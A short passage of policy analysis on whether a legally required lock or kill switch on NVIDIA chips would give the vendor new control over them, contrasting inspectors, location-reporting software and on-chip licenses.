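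NVIDIA's opposition to kill switches suggests that it expects to lose more from a government lock than it could gain by exploiting one. That could change if Congress made a lock compulsory. NVIDIA would then lose some foreign customers whether or not it exploited the lock, so it would have good reason to earn what it could from those who stayed.

The risk depends on what the law requires. An inspector counting chips in a data center gives the vendor no new control over them. Software that reports a chip's location gives the vendor information, and a license on the chip could give the vendor some control over whether the chip runs.
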